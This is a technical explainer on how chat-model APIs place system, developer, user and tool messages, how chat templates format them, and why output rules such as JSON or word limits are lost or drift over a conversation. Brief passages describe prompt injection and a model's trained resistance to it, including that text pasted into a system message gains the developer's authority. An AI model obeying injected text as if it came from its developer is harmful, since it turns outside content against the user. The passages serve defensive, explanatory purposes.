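# System, user and assistant roles in chat-model APIs, and why models stop following output constraints

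## What does a chat model receive when a conversation is sent to it?

A chat model is a large language model, a program that predicts text, trained to reply to messages. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Applications use these models through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for sending requests to a provider's servers and getting replies. Each request contains the conversation as a list of messages. Every message has a role, a label such as system, user or assistant that shows whose words it contains. Developers use the system role, or an equivalent, for instructions that apply throughout the conversation. Many of these are output constraints, rules about the form of a reply, such as "answer in JSON" or "at most 50 words".

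A model may follow such a rule for ten replies and break it on the eleventh. To find out why, a developer has to know what input the model received for the eleventh reply, which the list of messages in the application's code shows only indirectly.

### Tokens, and a model without memory

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, has 201,088 entries (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If *x* is the initial sequence and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the model computes P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), the probability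 of each token given all the tokens before it. The calculation uses only those earlier tokens and the model's weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

A model's context is everything it reads when it writes a reply, and the context window is the maximum length of that context. OpenAI counts input tokens, output tokens and reasoning tokens (text the model writes for itself before it answers) towards the limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the input includes the system prompt, every message, any images or documents, and the descriptions of tools the model may use. Anthropic's current models have a million-token window, and some older ones have 200,000 tokens.

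The model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time, so the input grows with each turn. In an example there, a first request containing only a two-word greeting came to 12 input tokens, and the follow-up, which contained that greeting, Claude's one-word answer and a new question, came to 30. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) notes that a conversation continues across these independent calls, so the context has to contain whatever the model needs from earlier turns.

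Both providers also offer to store the history. With OpenAI, an application can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which expire five minutes after the last request. The application then doesn't have to resend old messages, but this gives the model no memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input with each request.

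The model has no independent record to check the conversation history against. Anthropic notes that a developer, rather than Claude, may have written the earlier assistant turns in a request. These invented replies arrive in the same form as replies the model actually gave.

### The roles

Peleg Pelc and colleagues count four roles in current APIs. OpenAI has a fifth, the developer role.

- **System**: text that frames the whole conversation, usually placed at its beginning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how companies turn raw language models into assistants, describes it as instructions that neither come from the user nor appear to the user. They may set a persona or supply the date.
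- **Developer**: instructions from the people who built the application. Where this role exists, the system message can hold more basic settings.
- **User**: messages from the person (or program) using the application.
- **Assistant**: the model's own replies.
- **Tool**: the result of something the model asked the application to run, such as a search or a calculation.

A developer's standing instruction may go in a system message in one API and a developer message in another, and some APIs have a separate field for it. "System instruction" here means any of these. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the roles when instructions conflict, with system first and tool last. That ranking doesn't establish whether a model will follow a format rule that conflicts with nothing for longer under one role than under another.

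### From messages to a single sequence

The model takes only a sequence of tokens, so a rule called the chat template turns the list of labelled messages into a single sequence. For openly available models, the template is usually a short script stored with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Lambert prints a complete template, which is derived from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), an early OpenAI format, and is simple enough to follow by hand.

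In this example, the system message is "Answer only in JSON", the user asks "Which planets have rings?", and the assistant has not yet replied. JSON is a text format for data, with braces and quoted field names, that programs can read. An application that expects JSON will often break if it receives an ordinary sentence instead. The script then does the following:

1. It checks whether the first message has the system role. After that message, user and assistant must alternate, and the script stops with an error if they do not.
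2. It writes a token that marks the beginning of the whole sequence.
3. For the system message it writes a special token that opens a message, the word "system" and a line break. Then come the words "Answer only in JSON", a special token that closes the message, and another line break.
4. It treats the question in the same way, with the word "user" after the opening token.
5. It writes the opening token once more, the word "assistant" and a line break, and stops there.

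The sequence ends just inside an empty assistant message. The next token the model produces is the first token of its reply, and the reply runs until the model produces the closing token. If step 5 is left out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. (Hugging Face hosts open models and maintains a widely used software library for running them.) A developer can also extend step 5 with the first characters of the reply, such as an opening brace, so that the model continues a JSON object.

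When the user asks a second question, the application adds the first reply and the new question to its list, and the template formats the whole list again. The JSON rule still appears near the beginning because the application sent it again. By the tenth question, the rule is still one short line, but nineteen messages follow it.

The same conversation looks different in harmony, the format OpenAI made for gpt-oss. Each message opens with a special token and the name of the role, a second special token separates this header from the text, and a third closes the message. In the sample that OpenAI publishes with its harmony software, the system message holds settings such as the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort. The developer's instruction goes in a separate developer message under the heading "Instructions". In the sample this instruction is "Always respond in riddles",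 and the JSON rule would go in the same place. The user's question follows, and the sequence ends with the opening token and the word "assistant".

| | ChatML-style template | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a message | opening token, role name, line break | opening token, role name, separating token |
| End of a message | closing token, line break | closing token |
| Place of the JSON rule | system message | developer message |
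| Last item before the reply | the word "assistant" and a line break | the word "assistant" |
| What the model writes first | the reply itself | the rest of the header, including a channel |

The channel in the last row has no equivalent in the ChatML-style template. A gpt-oss model assigns each message to one of three channels: *analysis* for reasoning, *commentary* for tool calls, and *final* for the answer the user sees. An output constraint normally applies only to the final channel. If an application combined the channels, a JSON answer would have prose in front of it, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model had broken the constraint.

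*Gemma* (2024), the technical report on Google's open Gemma models, lists labels for only two roles, user and model, so a system instruction has no label of its own.

### Where the markers get their force

A model trained only on large amounts of general text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, generated the name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and gambling legislation. Tülu 3, a chat model of the same size, generated George W. Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

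The difference comes from further training on example conversations formatted with the template. The training software usually scores the model only on its predictions of the assistant's words, so the model learns what should follow an assistant marker but isn't trained to write the user's questions. Lambert includes an exercise that lets readers watch this change in a one-billion-parameter model. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

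The markers a model learns are a matter of convention. Hugging Face compares two chat models made from the same base, Mistral-7B. One was trained with a pair of instruction tags around each user message, and the other with a role tag before every message.

Early formats labelled turns with the plain words "Human:" and "Assistant:" instead of special tokens. This helps because a base model has already seen many dialogues written that way. But the same words also appear in ordinary text, and a model may struggle to tell the two uses apart. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives this as the reason for choosing ChatML. ChatML's special tokens do not occur in the general training text, so a model learns their meaning only in later training.

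The role attached to a piece of text can considerably change how a model treats it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit the work. In other runs, they presented the same claim, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry in a system message. Across twelve combinations of model and task, presenting the claim in one of these roles instead of in the model's own reasoning raised the rate at which the model explicitly named it as wrong by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in ten of the twelve.

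The headline range overstates the effect of the label alone, because the comparison run had no second copy of the claim. A model might notice an error more readily because it sees it twice, or because it sees it in a separate message. Comparisons among the outside roles are cleaner, since each of those runs contains the extra copy. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, the gain was 60 points with a user label and 3 points with a tool label. Each run had only 30 problems, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Other models showed much smaller gaps between the same two labels, and Qwen2.5 72B gained 27 points under both. So labels can change behaviour a good deal, and the size of the effect depends on how each model learned them.

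### When the template does not match the training

If training gives the markers their meaning, the wrong markers should worsen a model's output, and the makers of these models warn that they do. OpenAI states that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without harmony. Hugging Face expects "drastically worse performance" from the wrong control tokens, and also advises against letting software add the beginning-of-sequence token a second time. *Gemma* states that a model can still write coherent text without its format, but that such input is unlike what it saw in training and will very likely produce worse output. None of these warnings includes a measurement of the effect.

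*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) comes closer to one. Mavrin started from a large gap between published and independent results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs bugs in real software. OpenAI reported 62.4% for the larger gpt-oss model, while the public leaderboard, which runs models through general-purpose software, showed 26%. Mavrin wrote software that builds the harmony sequence directly, without converting messages to the more common Chat Completions format. With it, the smaller model scored 60.4%, compared with a published 60.7%. At a lower reasoning setting it scored 53.3%, compared with a published 53.2%.

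However, besides using the native format, he supplied the tools the model seems to have had in training. In the leaderboard logs, the larger model had called one missing tool, for editing files, 860 times. Much of the gap may therefore come from the tools, and we can't tell from his results how much the format contributed. He did observe one difference related to format. The model used the tools reliably only after he moved their descriptions from the developer message to the system message. He gives call rates only for the system placement, so the size of that difference is unknown.

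Most developers don't see this happen, because OpenAI or a hosting company runs the model and applies the template for them. Mismatches are mainly a risk for people who run open models themselves or write their own serving software. According to OpenAI's model card, the reasoning from past assistant turns should be removed before the next one, so even a correct template can produce a sequence shorter than the stored conversation.

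### Instruction loss and instruction drift

Providers also use two techniques to make long conversations affordable. Prompt caching reuses the processing already done on an unchanged beginning of the context. This lowers the cost, but the cached tokens are still part of the model's input and still take up room in the window. Compaction changes the model's input. As Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, it replaces older history with a summary once the conversation passes a set number of tokens.

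Suppose now that the planets application gets valid JSON for eleven replies and a chatty paragraph on the twelfth.

The rule may have dropped out of the context. This instruction loss can happen when a programmer resends the user and assistant messages but forgets the system message. Some chat interfaces, including Anthropic's claude.ai, can also discard the oldest text first when the context window fills up. Or a summary of the conversation may include what the user learned about Saturn but omit the rule that every answer had to be JSON. The format may not fail until some turns after the rule is gone, because the eleven earlier replies, if they are still in the history, give the model a pattern to imitate.

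In the other case, the rule is still at the top of the sequence, word for word, but the model answers in prose anyway. This is instruction drift, in which a model follows an instruction less as the conversation goes on, even though the instruction remains in its context. In the notation used above, drift differs from loss because *x* still contains the rule, but the probability that the reply follows it has fallen as *x* has grown.

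Users can't tell whether a format rule was missing from the model's input or the model received it and didn't follow it, since in both cases the program gets prose instead of JSON. Developers can distinguish the two by checking the input for the failed reply. Someone running an open model can print the sequence the template produced. A developer using a hosted model can log the full request, but if the provider stores or compacts the history, the request doesn't contain everything the model read. OpenAI's compaction carries earlier material forward in an encrypted item that people can't read, so they can't check whether a rule in the compacted messages survived. The model might also receive a weaker version of the rule, for example if a summary turns "Answer only in JSON" into a remark that the user likes structured answers.

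Putting the rule back into the context removes the cause of instruction loss. But a model that has drifted still has the rule in its input, and only an experiment can show whether it will follow a second copy any better than the first.

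## How do the main APIs accept system instructions?

Developers can send the same instruction, such as "Reply in at most 50 words", to any provider's model, but the APIs differ in where it goes. Some have a separate field outside the message list, some accept the instruction as a message in the list, and OpenAI and Anthropic now allow both. The placement affects the instruction's role and, with some models, its distance from the latest question.

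### A separate field for the rule

OpenAI recommends its Responses API for new text applications, in preference to the older Chat Completions API. In its simplest form, a request has one field for the developer's instructions and another for the user's text:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "instructions": "Reply in at most 50 words.",
  "input": "Which planets have rings?"
}
```

According to OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, the `instructions` field holds a system or developer message that OpenAI inserts into the model's context. A plain string counts as developer text in `instructions` and as user text in `input`.

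Anthropic has a field named `system`, which stands beside the list of messages:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 1024,
  "system": "Reply in at most 50 words.",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Which planets have rings?"}
  ]
}
```

The API cuts off the reply when it reaches the `max_tokens` limit, even in the middle of a sentence. The limit doesn't make the model write more concisely, so it can't replace an instruction to be brief.

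Google's field is `system_instruction`. In generateContent, Google's older API, the request has this form, which follows Google Cloud's *Use system instructions*:

```json
{
  "system_instruction": {
    "parts": [{"text": "Reply in at most 50 words."}]
  },
  "contents": {
    "role": "user",
    "parts": {"text": "Which planets have rings?"}
  }
}
```

The messages are under `contents`, and the model's replies have the role "model" instead of "assistant". Google Cloud warns that some models do not accept a system instruction.

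Google now steers new projects toward its *Interactions API*, which became generally available in June 2026. It still supports generateContent but classes it as legacy. The newer API keeps the name `system_instruction`, but it records a conversation as a series of steps with names such as `user_input` and `model_output`.

Nova, Amazon's own family of models, uses the same field name as Anthropic. The format in AWS's *Using the system role* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business) has a list of text blocks in that field:

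```json
{
  "system": [{"text": "Reply in at most 50 words."}],
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user",
     "content": [{"text": "Which planets have rings?"}]}
  ]
}
```

In all four formats the rule is separate from the conversation itself, so an application can change it without editing the messages, but can also omit it by mistake. OpenAI and Google do not carry the field over when a new request continues a stored conversation.

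### A message inside the conversation

The Responses API also accepts a list of messages in `input`, and each can have the role user, assistant, system or developer. The 50-word rule then becomes the first item in that list:

```json
{"role": "developer", "content": "Reply in at most 50 words."}
```

OpenAI calls a request written this way "roughly equivalent" to one that uses `instructions`. But when an application continues a stored conversation, the initial developer message stays in it, while `instructions` applies to a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*.

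An application that uses both forms can give the model two length limits, such as 100 words in a stored developer message and 50 in `instructions`. In *About System Message on Response API*, a participant in OpenAI's developer forum explains that OpenAI puts the text of `instructions` ahead of all the stored messages and does not remove any earlier developer message. This account is unofficial, but it fits OpenAI's description of the field as an inserted message.

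The names "system" and "developer" are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, listed a developer role "formerly 'system'" and a separate platform role for messages that OpenAI itself adds. Older tutorials therefore use "system" for what newer ones call "developer". The current API accepts either label and ranks both above the user, but in gpt-oss they are separate roles.

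Anthropic adopted this design later. In 2025, Claude accepted only one system message, at the start of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software. In 2026, Anthropic began to allow system messages later in the conversation. A late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* lists support in Claude Opus 4.8 and ten later models, up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

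AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which covers the same feature in Amazon's Bedrock service, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as a supported model, but Anthropic's list omits it. A model that doesn't support the feature rejects the request with a 400 error, so a single test call shows whether a model supports it.

Anthropic added the feature mainly to reduce cost, since changing the top-level field forces the servers to process the whole conversation again. It also lets developers put a rule close to the latest question with the developer's authority behind it. Before, they had to put a late instruction in a user message.

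### Where Anthropic allows a system message

A system message that carries text has to meet three conditions:

1. It cannot be the first entry in `messages`. A rule that applies from the start belongs in the top-level field.
2. It must come directly after a user message, or after an assistant turn that ends with the result of a server tool, which is a tool that Anthropic runs itself.
3. It must be the last entry in the list, or an assistant turn must come next.

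Suppose the planets application has answered six questions with no length limit, and the developer now wants one. The application adds the user's seventh question to the list, followed by the system message "From now on, reply in at most 50 words". The rule is the last message in Claude's input when it writes its seventh reply. When the user asks an eighth question, the application sends the whole list again, with the rule now between the seventh question and the seventh reply. This position also meets the conditions.

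The API would return a 400 error if the rule came before the seventh question, because it would then be between an assistant reply and a user message. A developer might prefer that position because instructions usually come before the material they apply to.

Anthropic's API has no tool role. The application returns the result of a tool call, such as a search or calculation, in a user message, so a system message can directly follow a tool result. It cannot come between the model's tool request and the result. Anthropic treats two consecutive system messages as a single section and applies the placement rules to them together.

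A message that has no text and only changes how much effort the model puts into its reasoning is exempt, and can come first. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent, developers can't edit the agent's `system` field during a session. Instead, they send a `system.message` event, which applies to that turn and all later ones.

The wording of a late system message affects how well it works. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, including those in system messages, so a statement of what has changed works better than "ignore what the user said." One of Anthropic's samples gives a reason for a length limit: "The reader is on call: keep this reply under 50 words." A setting now in beta limits such a message to a single turn. Anthropic also warns against pasting web pages or tool output into a system message, because Claude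 would then treat a stranger's text as if the developer had written it.

While Claude is using tools, a user may type something new, such as a request to update the changelog as well. On most models, the application can pass this on in a system message after the next tool result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore it there. Anthropic trained both to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that a model will follow them, so they can mistake a system message right after a tool result for untrusted text. For these two models, Anthropic says to put the user's words in the same user message as the tool results, as a text block after the last result.

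Anthropic still recommends a separate system message, after that user message, for reminders from the application itself. But if the user has typed nothing new, the reminder comes directly after a tool result, where Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may disregard it. A developer who wants to rely on a late 50-word reminder in a tool-using application should first test it on both models.

### When the user asks for something longer

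With the 50-word rule in place, a user writes: "Explain Saturn's rings in 300 words." The providers give different answers about what should happen.

OpenAI ranks system and developer messages above user messages, so a 50-word limit set in either should hold when a user message conflicts with it. The company compares a developer message to a function definition and a user message to the arguments passed to it, meaning that the developer's text determines what the model does with the material the user supplies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking as part of a wider "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level. When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher one.

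Anthropic gives the same answer for this case. Claude follows instructions in user messages, but system instructions take precedence when the two conflict. When system instructions conflict with each other, later system messages override earlier ones, and any system message in the conversation overrides the top-level field for the turns that follow. If the top-level field sets a 50-word limit and a system message after the seventh question sets a 100-word limit, the limit is 100 words from then on. Anthropic gives the message and the field equal authority, so the later one applies.

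AWS states that Nova's system prompt will "supersede" instructions in user prompts and carry over across all user turns. For developers who want a stricter hierarchy, AWS offers an extra paragraph that tells the model to decline politely, with a short explanation, any request that contradicts a system instruction. This suggests that Nova does not always follow the system prompt over a conflicting user request when developers rely on the system field alone. The extra paragraph suits topic restrictions better than output constraints. For example, if Nova followed it literally, it would refuse to explain Saturn's rings when the user asked for 300 words and the developer wanted a 50-word explanation.

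Google does not say in its guide to system instructions whether they take priority over user messages. Google Cloud says the model processes them before the prompt, but that does not establish which takes priority. Its sample instruction asks for complete answers "unless the user requests a more concise approach", which lets the user override it. A developer using Gemini can instead have the system instruction take priority by writing "Reply in at most 50 words, even if the user asks for more".

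### Models whose template has no system role

A company that offers a model only through its API can change how it inserts system instructions without developers noticing. An open-weight model's chat template is public, and some templates have no place for a system instruction.

Gemma 3 and earlier versions of Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, have no system role. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, last updated in March 2025, advises writing the instruction at the beginning of the first user message instead. The input for the planets application would begin with a user turn containing "Reply in at most 50 words", a blank line and the question.

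An earlier version of Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* explained that Google had not trained the models with system instructions. A developer could still label a turn "system", but Gemma 2's chat training would not have covered that label. Putting the rule in a user message uses a label the model was trained on, but it also removes any difference in rank between the rule and the user's own requests. When the user later asks for 300 words, both instructions are labelled as coming from the user, and the request for 300 words is more recent.

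Gemma 4 has a system role. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new control tokens and a separate system turn at the start of the sequence. This turn contains the 50-word rule, any tool descriptions, and a token that switches on the model's reasoning. The advice for Gemma 2 therefore doesn't apply to Gemma 4, and software that uses the same prompt format for all Gemma models will format prompts incorrectly for one of them.

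Mistral, a French company, has moved the system text twice. Mistral's *Tokenization* gives the default behaviour of mistral-common, the company's own formatting software, for each version of its tokenizer:

- With version 1, the software puts the system text at the start of the first user message. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and v0.2 use this version.
- With versions 2 and 3, it puts the text at the start of the *last* user message. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and Mistral Nemo use version 3 or a variant of it.
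- With version 7, which Mistral published with Mistral Large 2411 in November 2024, the system text has a marked block of its own at the beginning.

By the tenth question in a conversation, a version 1 model has the 50-word rule at the top of its input, with nineteen messages between the rule and its next reply. A version 3 model has the rule directly before the tenth question. The developer writes the rule only once, in the system message. When the eleventh question arrives, the software moves the rule in front of it, and the tenth question stays in the history without the rule.

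This affects how much we can trust comparisons between models. If Mistral 7B v0.3 kept to a word limit for longer than v0.2 did, the cause might be better training or where the rule appeared in the prompt. Readers can't tell which if the researchers report only that they used a system prompt.

Placing the rule in the last user message also has a drawback, because the model may reply to it as if the user had just said it. A participant in a Hugging Face discussion, *System Prompt added to last message*, gave Mixtral 8x22B a system prompt asking for Markdown and greeted it with "Hello". The model replied, "Sure, I can do that", announced its response in Markdown format, and only then greeted the user. The same user did not see this with versions of Mixtral that Nous Research had trained further. This is only one user's report, but an opening like that would invalidate a reply that had to be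 pure JSON.

In the notes for Mistral Large 2411, Mistral thanks users for their feedback on system prompts and announces "stronger support" for them, along with the separate block, so it seems to have recognised a problem. It gives no measurement of the improvement.

Other software handles system messages for the same models in different ways. Mistral's basic templates for versions 1 to 3 accept only user and assistant messages and raise an error for anything else. kani, a programming library for chat models, turns system messages for version 3 into user messages and prints a warning. In llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary computers, a change titled *Add `mistral-v1`, `mistral-v3`, `mistral-v3-tekken` and `mistral-v7` chat template types* includes a fallback for models without a system format, which writes the system text into the first message without any marker. So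 a developer can't tell from a Mistral model's name alone where the instruction will be placed.

The table compares the formats. "None stated" means the provider's formatting guide gives no rule for conflicts between the system text and the user.

| API or model | Place of the rule | Roles | Stated precedence | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, `instructions` | separate field | user, assistant, system, developer | above `input` | 2026 |
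| OpenAI, message | item in `input` | the same four | system and developer above user | 2026 |
| Anthropic, `system` | field beside `messages` | user, assistant | above user | late 2026 |
| Anthropic, system message | in `messages`, usually after a user turn | user, assistant, system | above user and earlier system text | late 2026 |
| Google, `system_instruction` | field beside the conversation | user, model | none stated | 2026 |
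| Amazon Nova, `system` | field beside `messages` | user, assistant | above user | undated |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | start of first user message | user, model | none stated | March 2025 |
| Gemma 4 | system turn at the start | system, user, model | none stated | undated |
| Mistral, version 1 | start of first user message | user, assistant | none stated | undated |
| Mistral, versions 2 and 3 | start of last user message | user, assistant | none stated | undated |
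| Mistral, version 7 | marked block at the start | system, user, assistant | none stated | November 2024 |

### What breaks in translation

Many applications write requests in one provider's format and use other software to convert them to another's. Renaming "assistant" to "model" is harmless, but a system message in the middle of a conversation is a problem if the target format doesn't allow one there. The converter can move the text to the system field at the front, so that it loses its place in the conversation, or leave it where it is as a user message, without the authority of a system message.

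Anthropic's own converter, which lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude, uses the first approach. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it joins all system and developer messages, wherever they appear, in the top-level `system` field. This was necessary in 2025 because Claude accepted system text only at the start. Claude's native API has since dropped that restriction, but the converter still moves the messages, and Anthropic directs developers who want a mid-conversation instruction to the native API.

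A developer who writes in OpenAI's format might give the 50-word rule at the start and repeat it as a developer message after every tenth question. After thirty questions the list contains four copies, one of them very recent. The converter moves all four to the top, leaving none near the latest question. If the replies then grow too long, the developer may conclude that reminders don't work on Claude, although Claude never received one in the intended place. Changing the rule causes a similar problem. "At most 50 words" and a later "from now on, at most 100 words" arrive side by side, with nothing to show when the limit changed.

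Some conversions fail with a visible error. In 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began sending system messages inside the `messages` list. People also run Claude Code with other models through vLLM, a program that serves open-weight models and can imitate Anthropic's API. vLLM's version of the API did not yet support the new role, so it returned a 400 error before converting anything. Syraxius reported the problem and proposed a fix in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*.

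A fix of this kind can replace a visible failure with a hidden one. agentgateway, a program that passes requests between applications and providers, received the same new messages from Claude Code. Its developers proposed merging them with the other system text, and their notes acknowledge that this loses each message's position. They apply the merge at a point that every request passes through, so it also affects requests to Anthropic, whose newer models would have accepted the messages in their original positions.

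Anthropic's converter also ignores some settings outside the messages. It ignores the `strict` setting for tool calls, so a program that relies on it may receive data in the wrong shape without any warning. It also ignores most other settings it doesn't support. OpenAI's `response_format` setting, which makes the model produce JSON, is an exception. The converter accepts it only with a strict schema, a full description of the fields the JSON must contain, and returns an error for the looser JSON setting and for plain text.

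In OpenAI's format, an assistant message can also have a `phase` label that marks it as intermediate commentary or a final answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex and later models, OpenAI asks developers to resend this label with the history, because dropping it can make the model perform worse. Converting a conversation to a format that has no equivalent label, and then back to OpenAI's, may remove the labels.

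When a converter stands between the application and the model, the application's log shows the request before conversion. A developer has to record the converter's output to find out whether the 50-word rule reached the model and where in the request it appeared.

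## How does stored message history carry or lose instructions?

Either the application or the provider stores a conversation's earlier messages. An application that resends the history also resends the developer's rule, unless its code omits it. A provider that stores the history saves the messages, but not always the settings. OpenAI and Google both treat the separate field for system instructions as a setting, so instructions placed there may not be saved with the history.

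### What carries over to the next request

In OpenAI's Responses API, an application continues a stored conversation by sending only the new question and putting the last response's identifier in the `previous_response_id` field. A developer message stays in the stored history, but the `instructions` field applies only to the request that includes it. OpenAI presents this as useful because a developer can guide one reply ("give a hint, but hold back the solution") without leaving that guidance in the history.

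Gemini's Interactions API has a similar field, `previous_interaction_id`, which restores only the inputs and outputs of earlier turns. Google tells developers to resend `system_instruction`, tool descriptions and generation settings such as temperature with every request where they want them to apply.

Anthropic stores no message history by default. It introduces its message threads as a way to send "only the new messages", but this description doesn't specify whether a thread also keeps the `system` field. Developers should test this before relying on it.

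| How the conversation continues | What carries over | What the application must send again | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, previous response | messages, including developer messages | `instructions` | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, conversation object | messages, tool calls and tool results | `instructions` | no 30-day limit |
| Google, previous interaction | inputs and outputs | `system_instruction`, tools, generation settings | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier |
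| Anthropic, default | nothing | the `system` field and the whole history | not stored |

When someone returns to a conversation after a stored response has expired, the application has to rebuild the history from its own records. If it saved only what the user saw on screen, the rebuilt history will not contain the developer message.

In the thread *Will developer role messages persist with previous_response_id in Responses API?*, a participant in OpenAI's developer forum tested the rule for developer messages. The first request gave GPT-4o a system message that made it a pirate with a secret treasure on Reef Island. The second request contained only the identifier of the first response and a question about where the treasure was, and the model named Reef Island. The island's name had appeared only in the system message, so that message must have reached the model again. Pirate language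 alone would have been weaker evidence, because the model could have copied it from its first reply.

### A JSON rule over two turns

Suppose the developer of the planets application puts the JSON rule in `instructions`:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "instructions": "Answer only in JSON.",
  "input": "Which planets have rings?"
}
```

The model returns a JSON object that lists Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The application saves the identifier of this response, `resp_1`, and uses it for the user's second question:

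```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_1",
  "input": "Which of them has the most moons?"
}
```

This time the model replies with an ordinary sentence about Saturn, and the program that expected JSON stops with an error. To the developer this looks like forgetting, and oddly selective forgetting, since the model still knew which planets "them" referred to. The contents of the context explain both halves of the behaviour:

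| Item | In the context for reply 1 | In the context for reply 2 | For reply 2, if the rule had been a developer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer only in JSON" | yes | no | yes |
| First question | yes | yes | yes |
| First reply, in JSON | not yet written | yes | yes |
| Second question | not yet asked | yes | yes |

OpenAI had stored the first question and reply, so the model could work out what "them" meant, but it had no rule about format. If it had copied the JSON format of its first reply, the fault would have taken longer to notice.

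Since the logged request doesn't contain the stored history, the developer has to put the context together from two places:

1. The stored messages, which OpenAI shows on a logs page in its dashboard and also returns through the API. The forum participants report that the log traces a chained conversation back to its first system message. Google's API returns a stored interaction with the user's inputs included.
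2. The settings in the failed request itself, above all `instructions` or `system_instruction`.

If the rule is in neither the stored messages nor the request's `instructions` field, this is instruction loss. The example is such a case, because the stored messages contain only two questions and two replies, and the second request has no `instructions` field.

To confirm the cause, the developer can resend the second question from the same `resp_1`, several times with the rule in `instructions` and several times without it. Repetition matters because the same input can produce different replies. The developer can also adapt the Reef Island test by adding a harmless invented fact to the instruction and asking for it on a later turn. A correct answer shows that the instruction reached the model, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret because the model may have received the text and still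 not reveal it.

Sending `instructions` with every request fixes the application, and so does putting the rule in a developer message at the start of the conversation. Sending `instructions` each time suits rules that change from turn to turn. With a developer message, the rule still applies if a programmer forgets to include the field in one of several places in the code.

OpenAI lets developers write reusable prompts in its dashboard, where colleagues who don't program can edit them. In *Using Reusable Prompts with Managing Conversation State via previous_response_id*, a developer reports that the instructions in such a prompt seemed to apply only to the first step of a conversation. The code could not resend them with later requests because their text existed only in the dashboard. The developer was leaning towards moving everything into the application's own configuration. This is one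 person's report, but it matches the rule for `instructions`.

### A rule can be in the log and still not reach the model

Applications that resend the full history avoid these problems but have a few others. The most common is probably sending all the messages without the `system` field.

On newer Claude models, the API can catch a forgotten `system` field. These models return blocks of reasoning that the application sends back on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API ties each block to everything before it, including the `system` field and the tool descriptions. If any of that changes, the block fails a check, and the API either returns an error or drops the block, depending on a setting. A forgotten `system` field can therefore cause an error on the second turn, before it leads to a puzzling reply much later. The API can't run this check if the application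 strips out the reasoning blocks.

The same guide describes how a conversation can temporarily lose a rule. A router, or a fallback after a refusal, may hand a turn to a model that doesn't accept system messages among the other messages. Anthropic advises leaving those messages out of requests to that model but keeping them in the stored history. If one of them set the 50-word limit, the substitute model wouldn't receive it, and a user would see a few long replies before the original model returned and the limit applied again.

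Single-turn system messages, the beta feature for temporary reminders, can mislead someone who reads the log. The reminder stays in the application's list after its turn because deleting it would alter the history that later reasoning blocks depend on. However, Anthropic omits its text from the model's input as soon as a later user message follows, and tool results count as user messages here. During a long series of tool calls, the reminder therefore disappears from the input after the next result unless the application adds it again. Searching the request would still find the expired reminder, so the input token count is a better way to check whether the model received it, since an expired message adds no tokens.

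### Truncation

When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest messages, but this also drops any rule they contain. Suppose the planets application keeps only the last ten messages, and the JSON rule is part of the user's first message, as it would be with Gemma 3. At the fifth question there are nine messages, so the model still receives the rule. At the sixth there are eleven, so the application drops the first message and the model replies without the rule. If the application instead sent the rule in a separate field with every request, dropping old messages would not remove it.

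Chrome includes a small language model that websites can use through the browser's Prompt API. Google's *Session compacting with the Prompt API* explains that the browser silently discards older conversation history when the context window overflows, though it also signals the overflow with an event, which a website can use to warn the user or shorten the history more carefully. If the new message is too long to fit even in an empty conversation, the call fails and the browser removes nothing.

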